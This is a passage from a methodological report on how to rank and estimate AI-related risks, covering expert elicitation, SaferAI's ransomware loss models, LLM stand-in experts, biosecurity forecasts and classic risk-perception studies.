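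If the judge gives frequencies and severities as numbers, each choice about priority puts a limit on the severity exponent. Suppose a judge accepts the first section's figures and ranks the grid attack above the pandemic and the pandemic above fraud. Ranking the pandemic above fraud requires an exponent above 1.028, and ranking the grid attack above the pandemic requires one below 1.074. Two comparisons are therefore enough to place the exponent in a narrow range, provided that the judge used the same exponent both times and considered only frequency and severity. Friedman's results show that it is risky to assume judges consider nothing else. A judge who ranks fraud low because its victims seem careless will appear to have a high severity exponent.

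Random pairs are poorly suited to this kind of analysis. Each of Friedman's respondents judged 15 random pairs out of a possible 4,950, so hardly any would have compared three risks all with one another, and nobody could check individual respondents for circular choices. An organiser who wants each judge's weights should give every judge the same short list and ask for all the pairs. Tsyganok and colleagues cite research suggesting that most experts can reliably rank and rate only five to nine items, and a list of seven needs 21 comparisons.

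### An order without sizes

The main limitation of pairwise comparison is that it ranks risks without showing whether any of them is large. If every frequency in the table of four risks were a thousand times lower, the judges would make the same choices. An official could learn which risk to address first, but not whether to spend a million dollars or a billion on it.

Like Borda points, the scores depend on which other risks are on the list. AI won 26% of its priority comparisons in Friedman's survey, where it was compared mostly with diseases, accidents and natural disasters. It would have won a much larger share on a list of speculative dangers, since it ranked above nanotechnology, physics experiments and asteroids.

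Mazzuchi and colleagues' model gave the wiring combinations strengths from 0.008 to 0.265 for broken wires, which they treated as relative failure rates. They planned to convert these into actual rates using one real measurement. One combination, with a strength of 0.048, was typical of the wiring for emergency path lighting, and American airlines must report failures of that lighting. For example, if the records showed a hypothetical two failures per million hours for that combination, the one with a strength of 0.265 would have about 11. The researchers had not finished calculating the real rate when they wrote the paper. The Federal Aviation Administration later used the workshop's results in developing its own tool for assessing wiring risks.

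This conversion needs the strong assumption that experts pick one wire over another as often as it would fail first. If one wire fails at twice the rate of another, and both rates are constant, it will fail first two-thirds of the time, so under the model experts will also pick it two-thirds of the time. But an expert who knows that its rate is double will pick it every time. The strengths therefore partly measure how hard the experts found the comparison. The model fitted the experts' choices acceptably, but that doesn't show that the strengths match real failure rates.

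For AI risks, fraud could provide the real measurement, but the conversion would still fail between fraud and an engineered pandemic. Every judge would say that fraud is more frequent, and a unanimous answer doesn't show how much more frequent it is. The organiser would need many risks with frequencies between the two, close enough together for the judges to disagree about their order.

An easier solution is to include familiar hazards with known death tolls and see which risks the judges place above them. This gives only a rough idea of each risk's size. Falls killed about 33,000 Americans a year and infant mortality about 23,000, but Friedman's respondents ranked infant mortality above falls for number of deaths. The organiser has to ask for numbers to learn whether an AI risk is likely to cost millions or billions.

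## Estimating expected loss from AI misuse

An estimate of expected loss supplies the sizes that a pairwise ranking lacks. One of the most detailed attempts for AI comes from SaferAI, a non-profit based in Paris. Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, present nine models of cyberattacks, from an amateur who diverts a company's invoices to a state that steals secrets. Each model multiplies four factors:

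expected annual loss = groups of attackers × attempts per group per year × chance that an attempt succeeds × damage per success

The first three factors give the frequency of successful attacks, and the last gives their severity.

### From ten criminal groups to $100 million a year

In one model, groups of about ten experienced criminals attack companies with 75 to 250 employees. They break in through a flaw in internet-facing software, copy the company's data, encrypt its files and demand a ransom. The modellers first estimated the loss from such attacks without useful AI, mostly using figures published by police, government agencies and security companies. A specialist reviewed the estimate.

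Nobody publishes the number of such groups, so the modellers estimated it. They started with about 700 "affiliates", criminals who rent ransomware from its developers. They assumed that 200 of these are groups of about ten, that 40% of the groups target companies of this size, that 40% of those both steal and encrypt data, and that 29% of those get in through a software flaw. That leaves about nine groups, which they rounded to ten, with a 90% range from 1 to 40.

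Criminals don't report failed attacks, so the modellers had to estimate how many attempts a group makes each year. A group's working hours would allow about 150, while an estimate based on records of successful attacks was about 350. The modellers chose 200, with a range from 75 to 500.

They then divided an attack into steps. Each percentage below is the chance of completing a step after completing the previous ones.

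| Step | Chance of success |
|---|---|
| Break in through the flaw | 60% |
| Run malicious code | 50% |
| Gain administrator rights | 70% |
| Find the valuable systems | 85% |
| Spread to other machines | 65% |
| Collect the data | 90% |
| Keep control from outside | 90% |
| Send the data out | 85% |
| Encrypt the files | 80% |
| All nine steps | 6.4% |

Ten groups that make 200 attempts each therefore succeed about 128 times a year. A success costs the victim about $650,000 in lost business and repairs. About 30% of victims also pay a ransom, which averages $550,000, so ransoms add $165,000 per attack. The expected loss is:

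10 × 200 × 0.064 × $815,000 = about $104 million a year

Murray and colleagues, who round the damage to $0.8 million, get $102 million.

Some of these inputs depend on one another. The modellers calculated 350 attempts by dividing the number of known successes by an assumed success rate of 10%. At 6.4%, the same records would imply nearly 550 attempts. The records provide some evidence about the number of successes, but little about attempts and success rates separately.

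### How experts supply the numbers for AI

No records show how much AI changes each factor, so the modellers asked experts. Each question described a test task and asked what the factor would be if criminals had full access to an AI system that could reliably solve that task but nothing harder. The tasks came from Cybench, a set of hacking puzzles, and BountyBench, a set of real software flaws. The team had a language model rank the BountyBench tasks by difficulty in four ways, then combined the rankings with a Borda count.

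*A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (Murray, Barrett and colleagues, 2025) describes how the experts followed the IDEA protocol, a variant of Delphi whose name stands for "investigate, discuss, estimate, aggregate". Each expert first works alone and gives four numbers: the lowest plausible value, the highest plausible value, a best guess, and their confidence that the true value lies between the first two. For example, an expert might answer that between 5 and 40 groups would attempt these attacks, most likely 12, with 80% confidence. An analyst then fits a curve that peaks at 12 and has 80% of its probability between 5 and 40. Experts choose their own confidence level because this appears to reduce overconfidence.

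A facilitator then leads the experts in a direct discussion of one another's answers, which a classic Delphi panel doesn't include. The experts don't have to agree. Afterwards each expert makes a second estimate in private, and the analyst combines these estimates mathematically.

The protocol has done well on questions whose answers later became known. *Investigate Discuss Estimate Aggregate for structured expert judgement* (Hanea, McBride and colleagues, 2017) reports good results in forecasting geopolitical events. In *Eliciting improved quantitative judgements using the IDEA protocol*, another team had 76 people in eight groups estimate 14 future events on the Great Barrier Reef, then compared their answers with what happened. The answers to SaferAI's questions can't be checked this way, because nobody will ever observe how many groups would attack if AI could solve one particular puzzle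 and nothing harder.

*Who to Trust?* (2018), which introduces ecologists to the protocol, advises organisers to begin by recruiting a diverse group. This is difficult when few people know both AI and cybercrime. SaferAI's team approached 43 experts, and nine accepted. Each expert had to give 50 sets of estimates per round, one for each of ten factors at five levels of AI ability. The work took so long that the human panel covered only the ransomware model.

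The nine experts disagreed far more about quantities, such as the number of groups or the damage, than about probabilities, perhaps because a probability can't exceed 100%. They also disagreed more about quantities as the tasks got harder. One expert gave a number that was a third of the estimate without AI, apparently having overlooked that estimate. Another gave the same answer for all five tasks.

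Murray and colleagues also checked whether each expert gave wider ranges when their best guess was far from the group's average, as they arguably should. The correlation was 0.8 for one expert and 0.08 for another. The width of a range therefore partly reflects the expert's habits, which matters because the simulation uses the ranges directly.

### Two groups with the same evidence

Murray, Papadatos and colleagues (2025), in *Mapping AI Benchmark Data to Quantitative Risk Estimates Through Expert Elicitation*, ran an earlier pilot in which experts discussed a single attack step in a two-hour online workshop. In that step, a criminal group develops malware and installs it at a large company. The organisers told the experts that the chance of success without AI was 25%. The experts estimated it at 30–35% with the AI models of the time and at 40–65% with a model that could solve the hardest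 puzzles.

The organisers had invited 20 experts. Eleven accepted, but some dropped out and two misread the question, so the estimates for the harder puzzles come from only five people. They discussed their answers in two separate groups. These are their estimates for the fourth of the five puzzles:

| | First estimates | Average | Second estimates | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Group A | 55%, 40%, 60% | 52% | 60%, 55%, 60% | 58% |
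| Group B | 35%, 32% | 34% | 33%, 33% | 33% |

The discussion narrowed the differences within each group but widened the gap between the groups from 18 to 25 percentage points. Group A thought a model this capable would greatly help the many criminal groups that lack technical skill. Group B thought the puzzles were too tidy to show whether a model could help with real malware, which involves many connected problems.

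Groups A and B disagree about facts, and a trial comparing attackers with and without AI could narrow that disagreement. An organiser who had recruited only one of the groups would have seen near-unanimous answers and might have trusted them. Murray and colleagues conclude that more puzzles won't help and that researchers need tests closer to real attacks.

### Language models as stand-in experts

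Nine risk models with many factors and several levels of AI ability need thousands of estimates, so SaferAI used language models as stand-ins for experts. The team prompted Claude Sonnet 4.5 to answer as five invented security specialists with different backgrounds.

Only the ransomware model has estimates from both human experts and stand-ins. The stand-ins' probability estimates were within 6% of the human experts' on average and never more than 15% away. Their quantity estimates were up to 70% lower. These differences compound when the factors are multiplied, and the human experts' estimate of how much AI raises the total loss was in places more than ten times the stand-ins' estimate.

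The stand-ins also agreed with one another more than the human experts did, which is unsurprising because one language model wrote all five answers. They sometimes gave a lower estimate for a harder task, although the prompt specified that the imagined AI could also solve all the easier ones. A second round did not improve their answers.

In two of the nine models, the stand-ins' estimates implied that the AI of 2025 made attacks less harmful. They partly justified this by arguing that AI tools could mislead skilled hackers. But some of the reduction came from the shape of their ranges. For quantities, the modellers use a curve whose average depends on its lowest value, its peak and its highest value:

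average = (lowest + 4 × most likely + highest) / 6

If the number of groups is most likely 10 but could be anything from 0 to 50, the average is 15. If a stand-in keeps 10 as the best guess but narrows the range to 5–15, the average falls to 10 and the expected loss drops by a third.

*Scalable Delphi* (2026) argues for using language models as stand-ins for experts because they are cheap, fast enough to keep up with new threats, and reproducible, so an auditor can repeat the exercise. These are real advantages, but a reproducible estimate can still be wrong. SaferAI's team had a specialist look for implausible values. In a separate test of such reviews, Murray and colleagues deliberately falsified three of the 12 probabilities they sent to a reviewer, who objected to all three. This suggests that a careful reviewer can catch large errors, at least in a familiar field. But a ranking of the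 nine risk models by AI's effect would still rest mainly on one language model's estimates.

### From four factors to a range of losses

The table multiplies the most likely value of each factor in the ransomware model. The figures with AI come from the stand-ins.

| | Without AI | Best AI of October 2025 | AI that solves all the chosen tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Groups | 10 | 12 | 17.7 |
| Attempts per group per year | 200 | 215 | 250 |
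| Chance of success | 6.4% | 11.0% | 14.1% |
| Damage per success | $0.82 million | $0.91 million | $0.95 million |
| Product | $104 million | $258 million | $590 million |

By this calculation, the AI of October 2025 makes the loss about two and a half times as large, mainly because more attempts succeed. AI has improved quickly, so the last column may now be more accurate.

Because such products ignore the ranges, the modellers use a simulation instead. A computer picks one expert at random, draws a value for every factor from that expert's curves, and multiplies the values. It repeats this 100,000 times. Drawing all the values from the same expert preserves any tendency that expert has to estimate high or low on everything. The experts have equal weight, so averaging the results amounts to arithmetic pooling.

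With the AI of October 2025, the simulated chance that an attack succeeds has a 90% range from 0.4% to 15%, and its most common value is 1.6%. Multiplying the most likely values for each step gives 11%, nearly seven times as high. An attack has to pass all nine steps, so one or two low draws are enough to make its overall chance of success small.

The total loss ranges from $9 million to $1.7 billion a year, with a most common value of $103 million. Its closeness to the $102 million calculated without AI does not show that AI makes no difference, because the $103 million is the peak of a simulated distribution and the $102 million is a product of best guesses.

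The range describes uncertainty about the average annual loss, not variation from year to year. The estimators see a 5% chance that the long-run average is above $1.7 billion, the top of the range, which is different from expecting losses that high in one year out of 20.

### Why the mean and the median can disagree

In the ransomware model without AI, the number of groups has the widest range, from 1 to 40, while the recovery cost varies only fivefold. Across the nine models, no single factor accounts for most of the uncertainty, but for rarer and larger attacks, damage can matter far more than frequency.

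Suppose a panel thinks that criminals will use AI to disrupt a payment network about once in ten years. It is 90% sure that the frequency is within a factor of 2 of this estimate, between 0.05 and 0.2 a year. Its middle estimate of the damage is $100 million, but here it is 90% sure only to within a factor of 20, between $5 million and $2 billion. If the two errors are independent and bell-shaped on a logarithmic scale, the logarithms of the factors combine like the sides of a right-angled triangle:

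√(0.30² + 1.30²) = 1.34

Here 0.30 is the logarithm of 2 and 1.30 is the logarithm of 20. The result, 1.34, means the annual loss is uncertain by a factor of about 22. Learning the exact frequency would reduce that factor only to 20, while learning the exact damage would reduce it to 2, so more research on how often such attacks happen would hardly be worth paying for.

The median annual loss is 0.1 × $100 million, or $10 million. The mean is about $57 million because the high possible values are much further above the median than the low ones are below it. The top 5% of possible values account for almost 60% of the mean.

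Suppose the same panel also estimates that one type of AI-assisted fraud costs about $40 million a year, and is 90% sure the true cost is between $20 million and $80 million.

| Risk | 90% range of annual loss | Median | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| Payment network | $0.5–220 million | $10 million | $57 million |
| Fraud | $20–80 million | $40 million | $44 million |

Fraud ranks first by median loss, so it is probably the costlier risk, but the payment network ranks first by mean loss. The mean is the right figure for expected loss, and unlike medians, means can be added. An insurer that covered ten risks like the payment network should expect to pay about $570 million a year, not the $100 million obtained by adding the medians.

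However, like the average of the five judges' probabilities, this mean depends heavily on the highest values. If the panel's uncertainty about the damage narrowed from a factor of 20 to a factor of 10, the mean would fall to $29 million and fraud would rank first by both measures, even though no best guess had changed. The ransomware results from SaferAI's human panel were similarly skewed, with a mean higher than at least three-quarters of the simulated losses. An organiser should therefore publish both figures and the range.

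Murray and colleagues acknowledge that people can't easily estimate extreme losses by intuition, and they recommend modelling them separately. Their curves also stop at a fixed maximum, so the simulation can't produce a disaster beyond it. The Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), a British research organisation, has studied one such disaster, a catastrophic cyberattack on the American power grid. According to a July 2026 report by Matthew van der Merwe, summarised on GovAI's *Threat Modeling* page, an attack would have to black out around 100 million people for roughly a week to count as catastrophic, about ten thousand times the disruption of any recorded cyberattack on a grid.

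### Fixing the severity: a study of epidemics

Organisers can also fix the severity and ask only for a probability. The Forecasting Research Institute did this in a study, published in 2025, of whether AI could help someone cause an epidemic. According to its summary, *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards*, the institute asked 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 generalist forecasters for the annual risk, in 2028, of a human-caused epidemic with more than 100,000 deaths.

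*Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards* reports that the median expert put the risk at 0.3% a year, rising to 1.5% if AI gained certain abilities, such as matching a top team of virologists on a test of solving laboratory problems. Most of the experts did not expect AI to match such a team before 2030, but when the researchers had existing models tested, OpenAI's o3 already did. The experts also thought that safeguards, including stronger protection of AI models against misuse and compulsory screening of synthetic DNA orders, could bring the risk back down to about 0.4%.

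Taken literally, the test result means the experts' estimate for a world without new safeguards was 1.5% rather than 0.3%. But experts who learn that AI passed a test years early may decide the test was a poor sign of danger, much as Group B doubted the hacking puzzles. They may also decide AI is progressing faster than they thought and raise their estimates further. An organiser who finds that a condition has already been met should ask the panel again.

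These figures would change the ranking of the four risks in the first section. At an assumed $10 million per death, 100,000 deaths cost $1 trillion, the same loss as in the invented pandemic, which had an annual frequency of 0.03%. If that frequency were 0.3%, the pandemic would rank first by expected loss, but the two judges who use an exponent of 0.9 would still narrowly put fraud ahead. At 1.5%, all five judges would put the pandemic first.

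The question, like the top level of the British risk register, sets no upper limit on deaths. If each such epidemic killed 100,000 people, a 1.5% annual risk would mean 1,500 expected deaths a year. If they killed a million people on average, it would mean 15,000. A single threshold can't show whether AI would make an epidemic deadlier as well as more likely, so it would help to ask about a second one, such as ten million deaths.

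### Checking the estimates against recorded losses

An estimate of expected loss is easier to test than a forecast of "significant" harm because analysts can compare it with actual losses. Murray and colleagues argue that if a model predicted a tenfold rise in damage and consistent yearly figures showed no effect, this would be strong evidence against the model.

*Estimating Global Yearly Cybercrime Damage Costs*, a GovAI paper, puts the worldwide cost of cybercrime at about $500 billion a year, with a 90% range from $100 billion to $1 trillion. The estimate relies on large surveys of victims because many never go to the police. A 20% increase over this baseline due to AI would add about $100 billion, enough to reach the level at which some AI companies say they would need extra precautions. But 20% of the low end of the range is only $20 billion, so a company can't confidently translate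 a percentage increase into dollars.

If AI multiplied all cybercrime losses by two and a half, as in the ransomware calculation, the total would pass $1 trillion. Repeated surveys would probably show the rise, but not how much of it was due to AI. The increase calculated for ransomware alone is only about $154 million, or 0.03% of the baseline, which no survey could detect.

As a narrower check, the modellers also scaled up the ransoms in their model from 100 criminals to the roughly 3,000 they believe are active, which gave about $600 million a year. Recorded ransom payments in 2024 were $813 million. The two figures are reassuringly close, but ransoms make up only a fifth of the modelled damage. Most of the rest is the cost of recovery. The estimate of that cost comes from a survey that asked companies about their most significant attack, so it may be too high for a typical one.

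### Multiplied errors and missing harms

Errors grow when an analyst multiplies many estimates. If the modellers overestimated each of the nine steps by 10%, the estimated loss would be 2.4 times too high. Murray and colleagues reply that experts can estimate a narrow step more easily than a whole attack, and that they avoid dividing a step when they have data on its overall outcome. They also acknowledge the opposite danger, that a detailed list of steps will miss some of the ways an attack could succeed.

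The factors may also rise together, because easier attacks attract more criminals. Suppose the number of groups is equally likely to be 5 or 15, and the chance of success 4% or 12%. If the two are independent, their product averages 0.8. If they are always both high or both low, it averages 1.0, which is 25% more. The modellers left out this connection to keep the model simple.

Other simplifications push the estimates up. The models assume that criminals have unrestricted access to AI and that defenders don't improve their own methods in response. Murray and colleagues argue that people can still get around the safeguards on leading AI models, and that attackers will probably adopt AI faster than defenders. Both assumptions are reasonable for 2025 but need checking each year.

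The choice of scenarios also affects the estimate. The modellers counted 560 possible scenarios by combining types of attacker, target and method, and they favoured those that were already common. They expected new kinds of attack to be a small part of the risk over the following 12 months, which is a less convincing assumption over five years.

Murray and colleagues count only monetary harm in their models, for simplicity and consistency. One of their examples of data theft is the attack on Vastaamo, a Finnish psychotherapy provider, after which a hacker blackmailed patients. A model in dollars would include the cost of the clean-up and any ransoms, but not the patients' distress. GovAI's baseline leaves out stolen intellectual property and damaged reputations because they are hard to measure. If a ranking includes only priced harms, fraud will tend to rank higher and losses of privacy or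 trust lower, whatever the judges think of them.

Expected loss uses a severity exponent of 1, so it scores the 128 ransomware attacks the same as a 1% yearly chance of one attack that costs $10.4 billion. With an exponent of 1.1, the single large attack would score about 2.6 times as high as the 128 attacks. Murray and colleagues recognise that some officials would rather know the chance that harm exceeds a certain amount. They also publish frequency and damage separately, so readers who give disasters more weight can recalculate the score, which they couldn't do from the $104 million figure alone.

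## Experiments that separate beliefs from weights

Two officials can accept the same $104 million estimate for ransomware and still disagree about whether it matters more than a rare catastrophe. To find out how much of a panel's disagreement comes from different priorities, researchers can give every judge the same facts or measure the judges' beliefs and priorities separately. Psychologists started with the second approach in the 1970s.

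### What people mean by "risky"

*Rating the Risks*, published by Paul Slovic, Baruch Fischhoff and Sarah Lichtenstein in 1979, compared how experts and laypeople judged the risk of 30 activities and technologies, from vaccinations to nuclear power. One group of experts and three groups of laypeople (members of the League of Women Voters, students, and members of the Active Club, a service organisation) ranked the 30 by risk, then scored each one. The least risky item got 10, so an item twenty times as risky would get 200. The League members and the students ranked nuclear power first, and the club members ranked it eighth. The experts thought it much less risky than the laypeople did.

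The researchers had technical estimates of annual deaths for 25 of the items. The correlation between these estimates and the risk ratings was 0.92 for the experts, 0.62 for the League members, 0.56 for the club members and 0.50 for the students. The experts apparently took "risk" to mean deaths per year.

The laypeople seem to have considered more than deaths in a normal year. When they estimated the death toll in a disastrous year, almost 40% of respondents expected nuclear power to kill more than 10,000 people, and over a quarter expected at least 100,000. The researchers concluded that this potential for disaster explained much or all of the gap between nuclear power's perceived risk and its death toll, though it mattered little for most of the other items. Across all 30 items, people also gave higher risk ratings to hazards that they dreaded or whose accidents they thought likely to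 be fatal. Dread, lethality and estimated deaths in normal and disastrous years together predicted the ratings of the League members and students with a correlation of 0.95. The experts' ratings were unrelated to dread or any of the other eight characteristics in the study.

Experts and laypeople disagreed about facts as well as rankings, so the rankings alone don't show that experts count deaths while laypeople give disasters extra weight. An official American study of reactor safety had put the worst credible accident at 3,300 immediate deaths, with odds of about two million to one against it in any year, or fewer than two expected deaths in a thousand years. A respondent who expected 100,000 deaths in a bad year, and thought such a year fairly likely, could rank nuclear power first by expected loss alone. The link between dread and perceived risk is also ambiguous, since people may rate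 a hazard as risky because they dread it, or come to dread it because they already consider it risky.

Rowe and Wright (2001) later reviewed nine studies in *Differences in expert and lay judgements of risk* and found little evidence that experts judge risk differently from the public or more accurately. The more recent of those studies had not separated expertise from social and demographic differences that also affect people's judgments.

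In *An Empirical Test of the Relative Validity of Expert and Lay Judgments*, Wright, Bolger and Rowe (2002) add that the original study had only 15 experts, from a mixture of fields, and that people asked about "risk" may consider more than frequency. They asked insurance underwriters and students directly how likely various causes of death were. The underwriters did only slightly better on several measures. Both groups ordered the causes well, but they overestimated the chance of dying from them and underestimated how much more likely one cause was than another.

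A judge's mistake about frequency can mislead an analyst who infers weights from rankings. Suppose one hazard is 1,000 times as frequent as another, and the rarer one is 500 times as severe. The frequent hazard has the higher expected loss. A judge who thinks it is only 100 times as frequent will rank the rarer one first, even with a severity exponent of exactly 1. An analyst who assumes that the judge knows the true frequencies will infer an exponent above 1.11 and wrongly report that the judge gives disasters extra weight.

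### An imaginary school with 22 risks

Giving everyone the same figures avoids much of this difficulty. Florig, Morgan and colleagues (2001), in *A Deliberative Method for Ranking Risks (I)*, complain that earlier ranking exercises described risks in very different ways, and that nobody had assessed whether the rankings were valid or reproducible. They developed a standard procedure at Carnegie Mellon University and tested it on 22 health and safety risks to students at an imaginary middle school.

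*Continued Development of Methods for Characterizing and Ranking Health, Safety, and Environmental Risks*, a project description from the US Environmental Protection Agency, which funded part of the work, explains that the method gives experts and laypeople different tasks. Experts describe each risk on a standard summary sheet. Groups of laypeople, chosen to resemble juries, then read the sheets and rank the risks as wholes. They also say how much weight they give each attribute on the sheets, such as expected deaths or deaths in the worst event, and the researchers calculate a second ranking from these answers. Participants rank the risks both alone and in groups.

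A small invented example shows what the second ranking adds. A hospital compares three ways in which its AI system could fail:

| Failure | Expected deaths per year | Deaths in the worst event |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong drug doses | 10 | 20 |
| Missed diagnoses | 6 | 1 |
| Breakdown of the whole system | 2 | 100 |

The analyst divides each figure by the highest in its column. If a judge gives expected deaths a weight of w and the worst event the remaining weight, each failure gets this score:

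score = w × (expected deaths / 10) + (1 − w) × (deaths in the worst event / 100)

If expected deaths get less than 50% of the weight, the breakdown ranks first. Between 50% and 71%, wrong doses rank first, the breakdown second and missed diagnoses third. Above 71%, the breakdown ranks last. Expected deaths already include those from the worst event, so any weight on the second column gives disasters extra importance, much as an exponent above 1 does.

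Now suppose a judge ranks the breakdown first when comparing the risks as a whole, but then gives expected deaths 60% of the weight, which puts wrong doses first in the calculated ranking. The judge may have misread the figures or chosen a weight carelessly, or the breakdown may have some bad feature, such as public panic, that the table leaves out. The conflict between the two rankings gives the judge a reason to look for the cause, which a single ranking would not do.

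Morgan, DeKay and colleagues (2001), in *A Deliberative Method for Ranking Risks (II)*, tested the procedure on 218 risk managers. The two kinds of ranking were reasonably consistent for both individuals and groups. The average correlation between two participants' rankings, where 1 means identical lists, rose from 0.59 at the start to 0.86 at the end. Participants rated their satisfaction with their group's ranking at about 4.8 on a scale from 0 to 6.

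The participants' rankings were similar even though they didn't always agree on the importance of the attributes. This can happen because a difference between two judges changes the ranking only when their weights fall on opposite sides of a boundary. In the hospital example, judges who give expected deaths 55% and 70% of the weight produce the same list. Agreement was lower on a set of risks that Morgan and colleagues call "high-variance", so the overall level of agreement depends on which risks the organisers choose.

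The school is also an easier case than a list of AI risks because its risks vary less in severity. None is a hundred million times as severe as another, so judges with different weights will reach the same order more often. Professional risk managers may also agree more than a mixed panel would. However, the method has worked fairly well in another setting. *Evaluating an analytic-deliberative method for ranking environmental risks* (2010) describes a trial in which five groups of eight or nine people ranked ten environmental hazards in a Chinese city. The average correlation between participants rose from 0.29 to 0.70.

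### The same sheets but different beliefs

*Examining the Effectiveness of Risk Elicitations* (2019) calls homeland security a "challenging example" of comparing unlike risks. In autumn 2012, 26 members of the American public each spent five or six hours in one of three workshops on ten hazards, including hurricanes, pandemic flu, a terrorist nuclear explosion and cyberattacks on infrastructure. Each hazard had a four-page sheet covering 17 attributes. Participants individually ranked the hazards, ranked the attributes by importance, and compared their hazard ranking with one calculated from their own answers. Each workshop then agreed on a group ranking. Finally, participants ranked the hazards individually again and could depart from the group's ranking.

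The last two columns of the table show the correlations as the typical (root-mean-square) difference between the ranks two people give the same hazard. For two random rankings of ten hazards, this difference would be about four places.

| Workshop | Correlation at start | Correlation at end | Typical difference at start | Typical difference at end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.29 | 0.77 | 3.4 places | 1.9 places |
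| 2 | 0.44 | 0.54 | 3.0 places | 2.8 places |
| 3 | 0.15 | 0.54 | 3.8 places | 2.8 places |

The improvement in the second workshop was small enough to be due to chance. Even after reading the same sheets and talking for hours, two participants typically ranked the same hazard two or three places apart.

Different weights can't explain all of the disagreement. The three groups ranked the nuclear explosion third, first and sixth, and they argued mainly about how likely it was. Some participants pointed out that no terrorist had ever used a nuclear weapon. Others thought weapons keep advancing and an attack was bound to happen eventually. The sheets gave wider ranges for this hazard than for any other, so people could accept every figure and still hold different beliefs. The same would happen with a sheet on engineered pandemics.

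Participants considered the greatest number of deaths in a single event one of the three most important attributes, along with average deaths and average severe injuries per year. But their final ranking was close to one based on expected deaths alone (correlation 0.83). Pandemic flu came first and cyberattacks last in both rankings.

It is unclear how much of the growing agreement came from learning. Participants said they had learned more from the sheets and the discussion than they knew beforehand, and that their groups had encouraged different views. But the group's ranking predicted a person's final ranking better than the person's own first ranking did. This could have happened because good arguments persuaded people or because people went along with the group.

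### What the AI surveys measured

Gruetzemacher, Pilditch and colleagues (2024), in *Implications for Governance in Public Perceptions of Societal-scale AI Risks*, asked about likelihood and impact separately. In October 2023 they surveyed 120 AI experts who had published at leading machine learning conferences and 400 registered American voters. The survey covered 18 risks, from loss of privacy to human extinction. Respondents estimated each risk's probability and rated its impact on a slider from "negligible" to "catastrophic".

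Voters rated the risks higher than experts did for both likelihood and impact. The two groups placed the risks in similar relative positions, and both thought existential risks less likely than economic or ethical ones but more damaging. The main exceptions were misuse, such as terrorist attacks, which voters considered especially likely and damaging, and existential risks, which voters considered more likely than experts did.

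Gruetzemacher and colleagues sensibly suggest using the two ratings to decide what to research. If people disagree about a harm's likelihood, researchers should study what might cause it, and if they disagree about its impact, how the damage would unfold.

The survey can't show how anyone weighs likelihood against impact, because respondents didn't rank the risks or choose between them. An analyst who multiplies the two ratings is supplying a weight that no respondent gave. The impact ratings also mix beliefs with values. The labels gave no figures for deaths or money, so a voter who rates the impact of a terrorist attack higher than an expert does may expect more victims, or may think the same number of victims is worse. The period respondents considered, "the next decade or two", was also vague.

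The results are best read as a record of views in late 2023. The expert results are shaky because the researchers emailed 8,000 experts, and those with unusually strong views may have been the most willing to reply.

*U.S. Public Opinion on the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2019) reports how likely Americans thought various AI problems were, and how important they thought it was for companies and governments to tackle them, which is closer to a priority. Data privacy, surveillance, digital manipulation and AI-enhanced cyberattacks scored high on both likelihood and importance. The researchers warn that the importance ratings probably already give less weight to improbable problems.

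An analyst who multiplied importance by likelihood would count likelihood twice. If importance equals frequency times severity, the product is frequency² × severity. Ranking risks by this product gives the same order as ranking them by its square root, frequency × severity^0.5, so the analyst would have unintentionally given severity an exponent of 0.5.

*Misalignments in AI Perception* (Brauner, Glawe and colleagues, 2024) estimated weights for risk and benefit rather than for frequency and severity. In the study, 119 academic AI experts and 1,100 members of the German public each saw 15 scenarios drawn at random from 71, such as AI creating many jobs or AI considering humans a threat. They rated each scenario's likelihood within ten years, its risk to themselves, its benefit and its overall value.

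The researchers then calculated how strongly perceived risk and benefit predicted overall value. Benefit counted about 3.2 times as much as risk among the experts and about twice as much among the public. The weight on benefit was similar in the two groups (0.62 for experts and 0.70 for the public), so most of the difference between these ratios came from the weight on risk (0.20 and 0.36).

These figures are weaker evidence about weights than they look. They come from comparing different people's ratings, and those who saw more risk in AI also saw less value in it. The comparison doesn't show anyone giving up a benefit to avoid a risk. Among the public, risk and benefit ratings correlated at −0.64, which suggests that many people's general liking or dislike of AI affected all their answers. Brauner and colleagues acknowledge that quick ratings of short scenarios capture feelings more than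 careful weighing. The experts' weight on risk is also imprecise, with a 95% range of about 0.08 to 0.31, so benefit could have counted two to eight times as much as risk.

The bigger limitation for a risk panel is that a single rating of "risk" already combines frequency with severity, so no analysis of these answers can recover the severity exponent. The newer Delphi panel of late 2025 has the same gap, because Saeri and colleagues did not ask the experts for their weights.

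### Asking for the weights

An organiser can ask directly. For example: how many separate accidents that each kill one person would be as bad as one event that kills a million? If a judge's answer is N, the judge's severity exponent for deaths is:

a = log₁₀(N) / 6

An answer of one million gives an exponent of 1. Four million gives 1.1, and 250,000 gives 0.9. An exponent of 2 would require a trillion single deaths, more than a hundred times the world's population. Because all the deaths in the question are certain, the judge's opinion about how likely pandemics are can't affect the answer. The organiser should specify whether the larger event includes knock-on effects such as hospitals collapsing.

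A second question tests whether one exponent fits a judge's answers. A judge with an exponent of 1.1 should consider one event with 1,000 deaths as bad as about 2,000 single deaths. Another judge might reasonably answer 1,000 here but four million for an event with a million deaths. That judge gives extra weight only to disasters above some size between 1,000 and a million deaths, which no single exponent can describe.

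If the risks have several attributes, organisers can use swing weights. The judge imagines a risk with the lowest value on every attribute and says which attribute would matter most if it rose to its highest value. That swing gets 100 points, and the judge scores the other swings against it. In the hospital example, the judge would compare a rise from 0 to 10 expected deaths per year with a rise from 0 to 100 deaths in the worst event.

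A statement such as "expected deaths deserve 60% of the weight" has no fixed meaning without the ranges. With the original ranges, this weighting makes 15 more deaths in the worst event count as much as one more expected death per year. Suppose the hospital adds a fourth failure, which could kill 1,000 people at once and has one expected death per year. If the analyst keeps the 60% and rescales the column, it takes 150 more deaths in the worst event to count as much as one more expected death per year. The breakdown then ranks below missed diagnoses, although the judge hasn't changed their mind about either. A judge who had answered the swing question would see the new range and give the worst event about 87% of the weight, which preserves the original trade-off.

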